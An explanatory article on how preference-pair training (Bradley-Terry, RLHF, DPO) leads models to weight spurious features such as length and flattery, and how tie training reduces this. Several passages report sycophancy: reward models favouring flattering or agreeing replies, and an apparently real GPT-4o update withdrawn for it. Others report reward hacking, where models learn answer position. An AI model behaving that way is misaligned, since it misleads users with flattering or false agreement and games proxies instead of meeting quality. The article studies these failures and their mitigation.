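# Slight preferences and ties as training data: how the strength of labelled preferences shapes what AI models learn

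## Preference pairs, training losses and the features of a response

An AI language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers later tune it with comparisons, in which annotators, who may be people or other AI systems, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. The two responses and their label make up a preference pair. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to produce responses that resemble the preferred ones. In many pairs, however, one response is only slightly better than the other, or the two are equally good. How developers handle these close pairs affects which properties of a response the model comes to favour.

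Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Answer A is "About 8 minutes and 20 seconds." Answer B praises the question, describes in three sentences how remarkable the journey is, and gives the time as "roughly eight minutes". A is slightly more accurate, B is much longer, and they are otherwise equal.

A data team can label A the winner of this pair. The pair is then a slight preference, which means that the label is correct but the true gap (how much better one response really is) is small. The team can instead judge the difference too small to matter and record a tie. It may later use that tie in tie training, a method that adds ties to the training data with each response winning equally often. The team can also discard the pair. A hurried annotator may mistake B's length for thoroughness and wrongly label B the winner.

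### From scores to probabilities

To learn from labels, developers need a rule that connects them to some measure of quality. The usual choice is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the gap between the sunlight answers is 0.2, the formula implies that about 55 annotators in a hundred will pick A and 45 will pick B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the scores as hidden strengths and the observed choices as a noisy reflection of them.

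The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 7.2 and 7 give the same probability as scores of 0.2 and 0, so a single score means nothing on its own.

The formula also treats all disagreement as noise around one shared scale, which is a strong simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against pretending that every disagreement is "just logistic noise". Annotators can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Scores fitted to choices therefore measure what annotators choose, which can differ from quality.

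### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers often build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

The difference inside the brackets, called the margin, is the model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2. At a margin of −2, where the model scores the loser above the winner, the loss is 2.13.

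Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. From the score, they subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

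Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of high reward with little drift. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

In this formula π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to the prompt, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z is expensive, because it requires a sum over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

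r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing beyond that difference. Putting it into the earlier loss, with w for the winner and l for the loser, yields the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

The scores now come from the language model itself. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy, and the margin is the difference between two implicit rewards. With β = 0.1, training must multiply the odds of the winner against the loser by about 7.4 to reach a margin of 0.2, and by nearly half a billion to reach a margin of 2. Factors this large are plausible because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities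 of all its words or word fragments, so small changes to each one compound.

Each step of DPO pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a weight of σ(−margin). The model starts out identical to the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

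### What a win/lose label leaves out

Neither loss accounts for the true gap between the two responses, because its inputs are just a prompt, a winner and a loser. A pair with a correct answer and dangerous nonsense has the same form as the sunlight pair. On a single labelled pair, the loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, however close the two responses are, so the formula sets no point at which the margin is large enough.

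Labelling the same pair many times can restore some of the missing information. If a hundred annotators label the sunlight pair and 55 of them choose A, the total loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2, which is the true gap in this example. Recovering the gap is harder with only one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, describes win/lose labels as mainly ordinal, meaning that they give the order of two responses but not the distance between them. It argues that models still learn something about strength, partly through the assumptions built into the modelling approach, but cautions that the loss alone may not recover the true probabilities when every training example is unique.

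Careful labelling makes this worse in one respect. If the team checks an astronomy handbook and all hundred annotators then choose A, every label is correct, but the 55-to-45 split that showed the size of the gap is lost. Training on these labels will push the margin well above 0.2.

The size of scores does matter later in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models that rank every pair the same way can still lead to different policies. For example, doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the model can drift further from where it began.

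"Preference strength" can therefore refer to three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | What it describes | Sunlight pair, for illustration |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | How much better one response really is | A is better by 0.2 |
| Reported strength | An annotator's answer when asked how much better the preferred response is | "B is much better", from someone who liked the fuller answer |
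| Margin | The model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser, at some point in training | 1.5, with A labelled the winner |

More data does not necessarily make the margin match the true gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. In that case, if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the learned score differences reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities exactly, including their biases. If annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will too.

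### Causal and spurious features

The sunlight answers differ in three features, accuracy, length and flattery, and a label that names A the winner does not show which of them decided the choice. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, distinguish causal features, which determine how good a response is, from spurious features, which are correlated with quality in the training data but do not determine it. They formally assume that preferences stay the same if someone changes the spurious features and holds the causal ones fixed. Adding a line of praise to answer A leaves it as accurate as before and no more useful, so flattery is spurious here.

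That assumption is too strong as a description of real annotators, who do respond to praise and length. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features can influence annotators, and call them spurious because they should not determine the model's behaviour once it is in use. Lamparth and colleagues define the term directly by quality, calling a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and all the other features are known. Length is hard to classify under either definition because a longer answer often contains more information, so length counts as spurious only when the content is held fixed. Which features are causal cannot be fully determined from preference data alone, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons.

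Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate such features by rewriting responses. From a plain answer about the benefits of exercise, for instance, they produced a wordier version with roughly the same content, a version in list form, and one with flattery about the user's "insightful question". The models they tested as judges preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Across five features, how strongly a response displayed the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The human figures rest on only 100 response pairs per feature, with three judgments each, but the results suggest that reward models can favour features that people, on balance, mildly dislike.

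Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which also includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this signal, in combination with other changes, had probably amplified the problem.

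A spurious feature can more easily reverse a model's preference when two responses are close in quality. Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The margin is then the sum of one part from the causal features and one from the spurious features. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the margin this way and calls the causal features "core features". Suppose also that the model gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. If the winner is more accurate by 1 unit and longer by 1 unit, the margin is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the weight on length does no visible harm. In the sunlight pair, A is more accurate by 0.2 and shorter by 1, so its margin is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the model prefers B. If A were more accurate by 1 instead, its margin would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the model would prefer A.

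### When conditions change

A model that favours length will look competent in most tests as long as better responses also tend to be longer, but it will perform worse when that correlation weakens or reverses. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing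 the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this problem as one that arises even though the system received correct feedback throughout training. They distinguish it from a loss of capability. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated well but followed that partner and incurred repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

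By this definition, the GPT-4o episode is not a clear case, because the users' ratings may themselves have favoured agreeable answers. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer match for language models. All the training data were correct, but the correct answer was always labelled A, and the models learned to choose by position. Moya and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training allows the same failure, and they use the term "policy misgeneralization" for a model that learns to optimize something correlated with response quality instead of quality itself. A team could label every pair correctly, including the sunlight pair, and still train a model that favours long answers if the better answers in its data also tended to be longer.

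## How ordinary preference pairs teach a model to use irrelevant features

Moya and colleagues explain this outcome with a simplified model, in which the features of a response are fixed and training changes only the weight on each one. It is trained on ordinary pairs, which come from the usual training data and have one response labelled the winner. Their main result is a formula for the trained weights, and it "generically" gives spurious features some weight. The exceptions matter because they include the textbook case in which annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only by causal features.

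Let d be the list of feature differences in a pair, winner minus loser, and let θ be the list of changes that training makes to the weights, starting from the reference policy. The margin is then β θ·d, where θ·d means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The DPO loss for the pair becomes:

loss = −log σ( β θ·d )

Setting β to 1 and starting from zero weights gives the loss for a reward model, so the same analysis covers RLHF.

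### From the first step to the final weights

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its d, with strength β σ(−margin), which is β/2 for every pair at the start. The initial average push is therefore (β/2) μ, where μ is the average of d over all pairs. If winners are longer than losers on average, length gains weight on the first step, even if no annotator cared about it. The spurious lean is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on a spurious feature.

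This does not settle where the weights end up, because the pushes weaken as the margins grow. To follow them, Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line:

σ(−m) ≈ 1/2 − m/4

This small-margin approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2. Putting m = β θ·d into it and averaging over the pairs gives:

average push = (β/2) μ − (β²/4) Σθ

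Here Σ is the second-moment matrix, a table of average products. Its diagonal holds the average square of each feature difference, and its other entries hold the average product of two different ones, such as accuracy and length. Training settles when the average push is zero, which happens when:

Σθ = (2/β) μ

With only two features the equation is easy to solve. Measure accuracy and length in units that make the average square of each difference equal to 1, and let r be the average product of the two differences. The weight on length is then:

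θ(length) = (2/β) × ( μ(length) − r μ(accuracy) ) / (1 − r²)

The two terms in the numerator correspond to what Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. Suppose that β = 1 and that winners score 0.2 higher than losers on accuracy, on average.

- **Spurious lean alone.** If winners are also longer by 0.1 and r is 0, accuracy gets a weight of 0.4 and length gets 0.2.
- **Correlation alone.** If winners are no longer than losers on average but r is 0.5, accuracy gets 0.53 and length gets −0.27, so the model marks long answers down.

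Theorem 4.1 extends this to any number of features, provided that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. If there is any spurious lean, or any correlation between spurious and causal differences, the spurious weights are generically not all zero. "Generically" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like the points on a single line drawn across a page. In the two-feature case, the exceptions occur when μ(length) equals r μ(accuracy) exactly.

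### One target margin for every pair

A negative weight on length looks odd when length and accuracy go together. It makes more sense once the formula is read as a least-squares fit, the method for drawing the best line through a set of points. Under the small-margin approximation, the loss on a pair is:

loss ≈ (margin − 2)² / 8 + 0.19

Minimizing the average loss therefore means bringing every labelled pair as close as possible to a margin of 2, whatever its true gap.

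Weight on accuracy alone cannot bring every pair to the same target margin, because it gives wide pairs large margins and close pairs small ones. Weight on length can help even them out. When length differences correlate with accuracy differences but average zero, the winner tends to be longer in wide pairs and shorter in close ones. A negative weight on length then lowers the margins of the wide pairs and raises those of the close pairs, which brings both nearer to the target.

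The target of 2 lies outside the range in which the approximation is accurate. The formula is still useful because the fitted margins on noisy data are far below the target. For example, the average margin is only 0.1 with a lean of 0.1 and no correlation. When margins grow large, the true loss curve is flatter than the approximation assumes, so the formula underestimates the weights. Moya and colleagues found that multiplying all the weights by a common factor restored the match with their simulations. This correction preserves the weights' proportions, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

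### The error that more data does not remove

When conditions change but the causal features behave as before, the average margin on new pairs changes, to first order, by β times the spurious weight times the change in the spurious lean. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.33 and length 0.13, and that winners exceed losers by 0.2 in accuracy and 0.15 in length. The average margin is 0.087. If winners are instead shorter than losers by 0.15, the margin falls to 0.047. If the lean disappears rather than reverses, the margin falls less, though length still adds noise to each comparison.

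Theorem 5.3 concerns how much of the resulting error a larger training set can remove. It measures error as the shortfall from the best weights for the new conditions, and splits it in two:

error = shift term + estimation term

The shift term is the shortfall that would remain if the model had trained on unlimited data from the old conditions, so it does not depend on the number of pairs, n. The estimation term comes from having only n pairs. Moya and colleagues bound it by a quantity that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound, apart from a small remainder due to a penalty on large weights. The bound assumes that margins are small, features and weights are limited in size, and the loss does not curve much more sharply under the new conditions than it did in training.

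In a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues increased the training set from 200 pairs to 50,000. Accuracy rose slightly under the training conditions, but it levelled off just below chance on a test that reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality. They report a similar plateau for a neural network.

The split holds for any training method, including one that learns the right weights. The theorem shows that more data of the same kind cannot correct a spurious weight that persists with unlimited data. Whether such a weight exists depends on Theorem 4.1, and therefore on its exceptions.

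### When the two channels cancel

Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only by causal features, and that the model represents all of those features. Let w be the annotators' own weights, with zeros for the spurious features, and let x be the feature differences between response A and response B before anyone has labelled them. An annotator picks A with probability σ(w·x). The average winner-minus-loser difference on such a pair is x multiplied by the chance that A wins minus the chance that B wins. For small gaps this difference in chances is about w·x / 2, so averaging over all pairs gives:

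μ ≈ ½ Σw

Substituting this into Σθ = (2/β) μ gives θ = w/β, so the learned weights are the annotators' weights divided by β, and the weights on spurious features are zero. In the two-feature example, annotators with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and none on length produce an average accuracy difference of 0.2. If r is 0.5, they also produce a spurious lean of 0.1. This equals r μ(accuracy), so the two channels cancel exactly.

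This works because annotators disagree. On the sunlight pair, they split 55 to 45, so 55 labels pull the margin towards 2 and 45 pull it towards −2. The average target is therefore the true gap of 0.2, which removes the unevenness that length was correcting in the least-squares fit.

The result also holds without the small-margin approximation. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes Bradley-Terry fitting as logistic regression on differences, in which each comparison contributes the observed outcome minus the predicted one. When the model has the annotators' own weights, its predictions match the true probabilities, so these contributions average zero for every kind of pair, however strongly the features are correlated. Those weights remain best under any new conditions in which annotators judge the same way, so the shift term in Theorem 5.3 is also zero.

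This is consistent with Theorem 4.1, whose proof lists exact cancellation as the exception, but it weakens the claim that the result holds "generically". The theorem treats μ and Σ as quantities that can vary independently, in which case cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Bradley-Terry labels based on causal features tie the two together and produce the cancellation every time. Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory depends only on the statistics of feature differences and does not require Bradley-Terry annotators. But DPO's loss is built on the Bradley-Terry model, so Bradley-Terry annotators are a natural case to examine.

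No published review or reply appears to have raised this calculation. The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents the paper to a wider audience, makes a strong form of the claim, that a model will put weight on how good a response looks even if the preference data perfectly match how good it is. Unlike Bradley-Terry labels, perfect labels contain no disagreement to reveal the gap between two responses, so every pair has a target of 2.

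Under the small-margin approximation, however, perfect labels do not always produce a spurious weight. Suppose accuracy is the only causal feature. If the winner's average advantage in length is proportional to its advantage in accuracy, the channels still cancel and length gets no weight. But if winners are longer by the same average amount in close pairs as in wide ones, length gets a positive weight because it raises the margins of close pairs towards the target. The post's claim therefore holds for many datasets with perfect labels, but it depends on how the features vary together.

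### What brings the spurious weight back

The cancellation depends on unbiased annotators, a representation of all the causal features, and enough training. If any one of these conditions fails, the model puts weight on length again. The figures below use the small-margin approximation for the two-feature example, with β = 1 and r = 0.5.

| Situation | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
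| Annotators judge by accuracy alone, and training runs to the end | 0.40 | 0 |
| Annotators also reward length a little, raising the lean from 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| The model has only a noisy measure of accuracy, half signal and half noise | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| The model does not represent accuracy at all | none | 0.20 |
| Training stops when the weight on length is at its peak | 0.25 | 0.08 |
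| A cap holds the overall size of the weights to about half its final value | 0.19 | 0.05 |

If annotators respond to a spurious feature, the model learns to weight it as they do. This is probably common, since real annotators respond to praise and length. A reader commenting on the tie-training post described a more extreme case, in which judges label entirely by a quick impression of what looks good. If that impression correlates with real quality at 0.8, the reader argued, the model will put nearly all its weight on the impression, because nothing predicts the labels better. The simulated annotators in the paper's main linear experiments responded to both spurious and causal features, so those experiments do not test unbiased judges.

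A language model may have no reliable internal measure of accuracy, particularly on subjects it knows poorly, but it can easily detect length. It then learns to use length as a proxy for the part of accuracy it cannot measure, even if annotators ignore length entirely. The data can also make two features impossible to tell apart. In one reward-model example from Moya and colleagues, a spurious feature and a causal feature differed by the same amount in every comparison, so no quantity of such data could show which one mattered. Training with both weights starting at zero would split the true weight of 0.1 equally between them. Theorem 4.1 does not cover this case, because the two feature differences are identical.

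**Stopping training early** can leave the model with some weight on length. The first step follows μ, so in the example length initially gains half as much weight as accuracy. Length later loses that weight, but slowly, because the correction depends on pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter, and strong correlation makes these rare. The weight on length peaks at 0.08, when the weight on accuracy is 0.25 (it eventually reaches 0.40), and then falls slowly towards zero.

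The paper's BT_causal simulation shows this pattern. Its annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model on causal features alone, and the causal and spurious features were correlated. Training ran for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs and was repeated with 30 random seeds. The overall size of the spurious weights overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted downwards, but was still above the prediction when training ended. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. The calculation suggests another reason, that the spurious weights were still falling towards zero. At the paper's settings, the weight on length in the two-feature example would finish at about a quarter of its peak and still be falling. Even with longer training, sampling error in the 10,000 pairs would keep it from reaching exactly zero.

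The spurious weights in the paper's other two simulations of this kind ended close to the predicted values, in one case after the correction for large margins. One simulation drew the feature differences directly, without annotators, and the other used biased annotators, who gave weight to spurious features.

**Limits on the weights.** Capping or penalizing the size of the weights has a similar effect to stopping early, because it keeps the solution closer to the direction of μ. This may partly explain the simulation in which accuracy on the reversed test stayed just below chance. Its labels depended only on causal features, so the calculation predicts that the spurious weights should vanish with enough data, but a cap of 1 on the overall size of the weights may have prevented this. The cap may not be the whole explanation. If each spurious feature was correlated with a single causal feature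 at the stated 0.75, its weight under a cap could be at most three quarters of the causal feature's weight, which is too little to push accuracy below chance.

Real preference training probably meets several of these conditions, since judges have biases, models represent quality imperfectly and training runs are short. The amount of harm is harder to predict. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets containing artificial shortcuts. In one, the correct solutions to arithmetic problems contained particular words, such as "number", that the incorrect ones lacked. They used DPO, a related preference method called KTO, and ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. They compared data in which 10% of the examples had the shortcut with data in which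 90% did.

Across the resulting 162 models, more shortcuts often, but not always, reduced accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions about a document when the preferred response was always "no answer". On the arithmetic problems, the accuracy of models trained with DPO and KTO mostly held steady, and some improved slightly. Shuieh and colleagues measured task accuracy, not how much the models relied on the shortcut, so a model whose accuracy held steady may still have learned it.

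## What a tied pair teaches

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy for unwanted weight on spurious features. A developer collects pairs of equally good responses and adds them to the ordinary pairs with balanced labels, so that each response wins equally often. The developer can flip a coin for each tie (random labels) or include each tie twice, once with each response as the winner (two-way labels). The loss function stays the same.

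Suppose two answers to the sunlight question both give 8 minutes and 20 seconds. One stops there, and the other adds praise for the question and padding. Careful judges find them equally good, but other training data have led the model to favour the longer answer by a margin of 2.

### One tie with both labels

With two-way labels, the long answer is marked as the winner in one copy of the tie and the short answer in the other. The model already favours the long answer, so the first copy pushes the margin up with a strength of only 0.12. The second copy pushes it down with a strength of 0.88, so the margin shrinks.

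If m is the model's score for the long answer minus its score for the short one, the average loss on the two copies is:

average loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

| Margin in favour of the long answer | Push up, from "long wins" | Push down, from "short wins" | Net push down | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
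| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

The net push fades as the margin shrinks and stops at zero. If the model favoured the short answer, the margin would start negative and the same pushes would raise it to zero. An ordinary pair has no such stopping point. Under the small-margin approximation, the loss is (m − 2)²/8 + 0.19 for one label and (m + 2)²/8 + 0.19 for the reversed label. Their average is m²/8 + 0.69, so the approximation gives a tie a target margin of 0, compared with 2 for an ordinary pair.

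Training on a tied pair changes only the weights on features that differ between the two responses. Both responses are equally accurate, so the tie doesn't affect the weight on accuracy. It changes the weights on length, flattery and any other feature that differs, including features the developer hasn't thought of.

A single tie constrains only the combined effect of the features that differ between the two answers. Suppose the long answer scores 1 unit higher on both length and flattery, and the model's weights are 0.5 on length and 0.1 on flattery. Training on this tie alone lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 0.2 and −0.2. The margin between the answers is then zero, but the model still rewards length and now penalises flattery. Bringing both weights to zero requires ties that vary the two features separately.

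Unbiased annotators would also produce balanced labels. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about quality, they split evenly when forced to choose between equally good responses. Annotators who like long answers would choose the longer one more often, and balancing the labels removes that preference from them.

### Equality and inequality

The difference between a tie and an ordinary pair also has a geometric form. Imagine a plane on which each point is a possible model, with its weight on accuracy measured along the horizontal axis and its weight on length along the vertical axis. Take an ordinary pair in which the winner is more accurate by 0.2 and shorter by 1. A model ranks this pair correctly if:

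0.2 × (weight on accuracy) − (weight on length) > 0

Every point below a sloping line satisfies this condition, so the weight on length can be slightly positive, zero or very negative. A tie between two equally accurate answers of different lengths requires the weight on length to be exactly zero. The tie therefore reduces the possible weights from a plane to a line, the horizontal axis, while the inequality removes only part of the plane.

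With more features, each tie removes one more dimension unless its differences are a combination of those in earlier ties. Ten spurious features would need at least ten suitably varied ties. Real training needs many more because it doesn't strictly enforce these conditions. Ties pull the weights towards the axis, ordinary pairs may pull them away, and training settles somewhere in between.

### How much spurious weight remains

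Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, so that 1 − α is the share of ties. Balanced labels make each feature difference in a tie appear as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign. The differences average zero, so ties add nothing to μ, the average difference that drives learning. Their squares do not cancel, however, so ties do add to Σ, the table of average products. Training on the mixture settles when:

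( αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie ) θ = (2α/β) μ

Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature in spurious directions. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. Ties penalize the squared weights only of features that differ within a tied pair. An ordinary penalty on large weights would also shrink the weight on accuracy.

In the two-feature example from the previous section, the weight on length becomes:

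θ(length) = (2/β) × ( μ(length) − r μ(accuracy) ) / (1 + t − r²)

The only new term is t, the average squared length difference in ties multiplied by (1 − α)/α. Suppose 30% of the data are ties and their average squared length difference is 5, against 1 in ordinary pairs, so length differences are about 2.2 times as large in ties. Then t is 2.14. With r = 0.5, the denominator rises from 0.75 to 2.89, and the weight on length falls to 26% of its former value.

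Corollary 6.3 gives an upper limit for any number of features:

spurious weight with ties / spurious weight without ties ≤ αλ₀ / ( αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ² )

Here λ₀ is the average squared difference on each spurious feature in ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity in ties. The corollary assumes that, within each set of pairs, the spurious features all vary equally and independently. If 70% of pairs are ordinary and the spurious variance is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the limit is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

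| Share of ties | Most spurious weight left, if ties vary as much as ordinary pairs | Most spurious weight left, with five times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

A small share of ties can therefore have a large effect if the tied responses differ strongly in spurious features. The limit depends on the proportions of the mixture, not the number of pairs, so it applies to the part of the error that adding more ordinary data cannot remove. The limit comes from the small-margin approximation, which overstates the push from ties when margins are large, by a factor of about two at a margin of 4.

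Ties also help if a developer stops training early. They have no average effect on the first step, when every margin is zero, but they slow the growth of the weight on length as soon as it rises above zero. With unbiased annotators and 30% ties of the kind described above, this temporary weight peaks at 0.04 instead of 0.08.

### The condition behind the general theorem

Theorem 6.2 extends the result to ties that vary some spurious features more than others. Its first part shows that adding ties does not increase the variation in a model's margins due to spurious features, and usually reduces it. This variation is measured on the model's own training data.

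The second part covers a change in the spurious lean after training. With a single spurious feature, ties reduce the effect of any such change on the average margin, to first order. With several, the theorem guarantees only that the effect is no larger than the worst that a change of the same size could cause under ordinary training, so a particular change could still do more harm than it would have without ties. The third part applies the earlier error bound to the mixed data and relies on the first two parts for the claim that the shift term is smaller.

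The theorem depends on Assumption D.2, which requires that adding ties does not strengthen the overall pull of the ordinary pairs towards spurious features, after allowing for correlations between spurious and causal features. Moya and colleagues include this assumption to rule out badly designed sets of ties.

This condition always holds when there is only one spurious feature and in the setting of Corollary 6.3, which we can show by first solving the equations for the causal weights. In the two-feature formula, for instance, ties enlarge the denominator and leave the numerator unchanged.

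The condition can fail if ties always vary several features together. Suppose length is correlated with accuracy at 0.95, flattery is unrelated to either, and ordinary training gives a weight of 0 to length and 0.10 to flattery. The developer adds 30% ties with five times the usual variance, but in every tie the longer answer is also more flattering by the same amount. The weights become −0.09 on length and 0.09 on flattery. Their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The model is now almost indifferent between the tied answers, but only because its bias against length offsets its bias toward flattery. Both biases would favour an answer that is short and flattering.

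### What happens to the causal weights

Ties have no direct effect on the weight on accuracy, but they change it indirectly. In the two-feature example, training settles with:

θ(accuracy) = (2/β) μ(accuracy) − r θ(length)

Ties do not appear in this equation. As they shrink the weight on length, the weight on accuracy rises or falls towards (2/β) μ(accuracy), the value it would have if the model could not detect length. The table gives the weights before and after adding 30% ties with five times the spurious variance, for β = 1 and r = 0.5.

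| Situation | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge by accuracy alone, and training runs to the end | 0.40, unchanged | 0, unchanged |
| Annotators also reward length a little | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.03 |
| Length is correlated with accuracy, but winners are no longer than losers on average | 0.53 → 0.43 | −0.27 → −0.07 |
| The model has only a noisy measure of accuracy | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.11 → 0.04 |
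| The model does not represent accuracy at all | none | 0.20 → 0.06 |

In the first case, ties have nothing to correct and do no harm. In the last two, length was a useful proxy for accuracy. Ties remove most of that help, but they protect the model if length stops predicting accuracy.

Moya and colleagues call the change in causal weights "decontamination" and tested it in a simulation with five causal and five spurious features. They measured how far the causal weights were from the values learned when the spurious features were set to zero. As they increased the share of ties, this distance fell to roughly a fifth of what it had been, close to the prediction. The overall size of the causal weights changed much less.

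However, a model that ignores spurious features can still learn the wrong weights for the causal ones. Suppose annotators give a weight of 0.3 to accuracy, 0.3 to detail and 0.2 to length, and that length has a correlation of 0.5 with detail and none with accuracy. A model that cannot use length gives detail a weight of 0.4, because detailed answers win partly for being long, and keeps accuracy at 0.3. Training on many ties moves the model towards these weights, so it stops rewarding length directly but values detail too highly. Ties do not correct the ordinary labels, so part of the annotators' bias can remain in the relative weights of the causal features.

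### Near-ties, and why ties are not enough on their own

Exact ties are hard to find because true quality is hard to measure. In a near-tie, one response is slightly better, but the developer still splits the training labels evenly between the two. Half of the labels therefore favor the worse response, which teaches the model that small differences in quality do not matter.

Let τ² be the average squared difference on each causal feature in the near-ties. If causal and spurious differences are independent in these pairs, the near-ties add this much curvature to each causal feature:

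γ = (1 − α)τ² / α

With 30% near-ties and τ² = 0.1, γ is 0.043, compared with 2.14 for length. In the example where annotators reward length a little, the weight on accuracy is about 4% lower than with exact ties, and the weight on length is almost the same. Moya and colleagues' simulation with the same values of τ² and σ² closely matched the formula.

Near-ties lower the weight on accuracy more when they make up more of the data and when their true gaps are larger. If they make up 90% of the data, γ rises to 0.9 and the weight on accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.21. In the same example, the model's reliance on length relative to accuracy falls only if the average squared accuracy gap in the near-ties is less than about half the average squared length gap. Above that point, balanced labels make the model rely relatively more on length, because they act like a general penalty on all the weights.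 Moya and colleagues leave open how much difference in quality is acceptable in tie training outside their simplified model. They judge that small causal differences are acceptable if the spurious differences are much larger, which is one reason the choice of ties matters.

Even perfect ties cannot replace ordinary pairs, because balanced labels favor neither response and so don't show which direction is better. For example, a model that prefers accurate answers and one that prefers inaccurate answers have the same loss on a tie between two equally accurate answers. If a model starts with every margin at zero and trains only on two-way ties, the pushes toward the two responses cancel on every pair and the model never changes.

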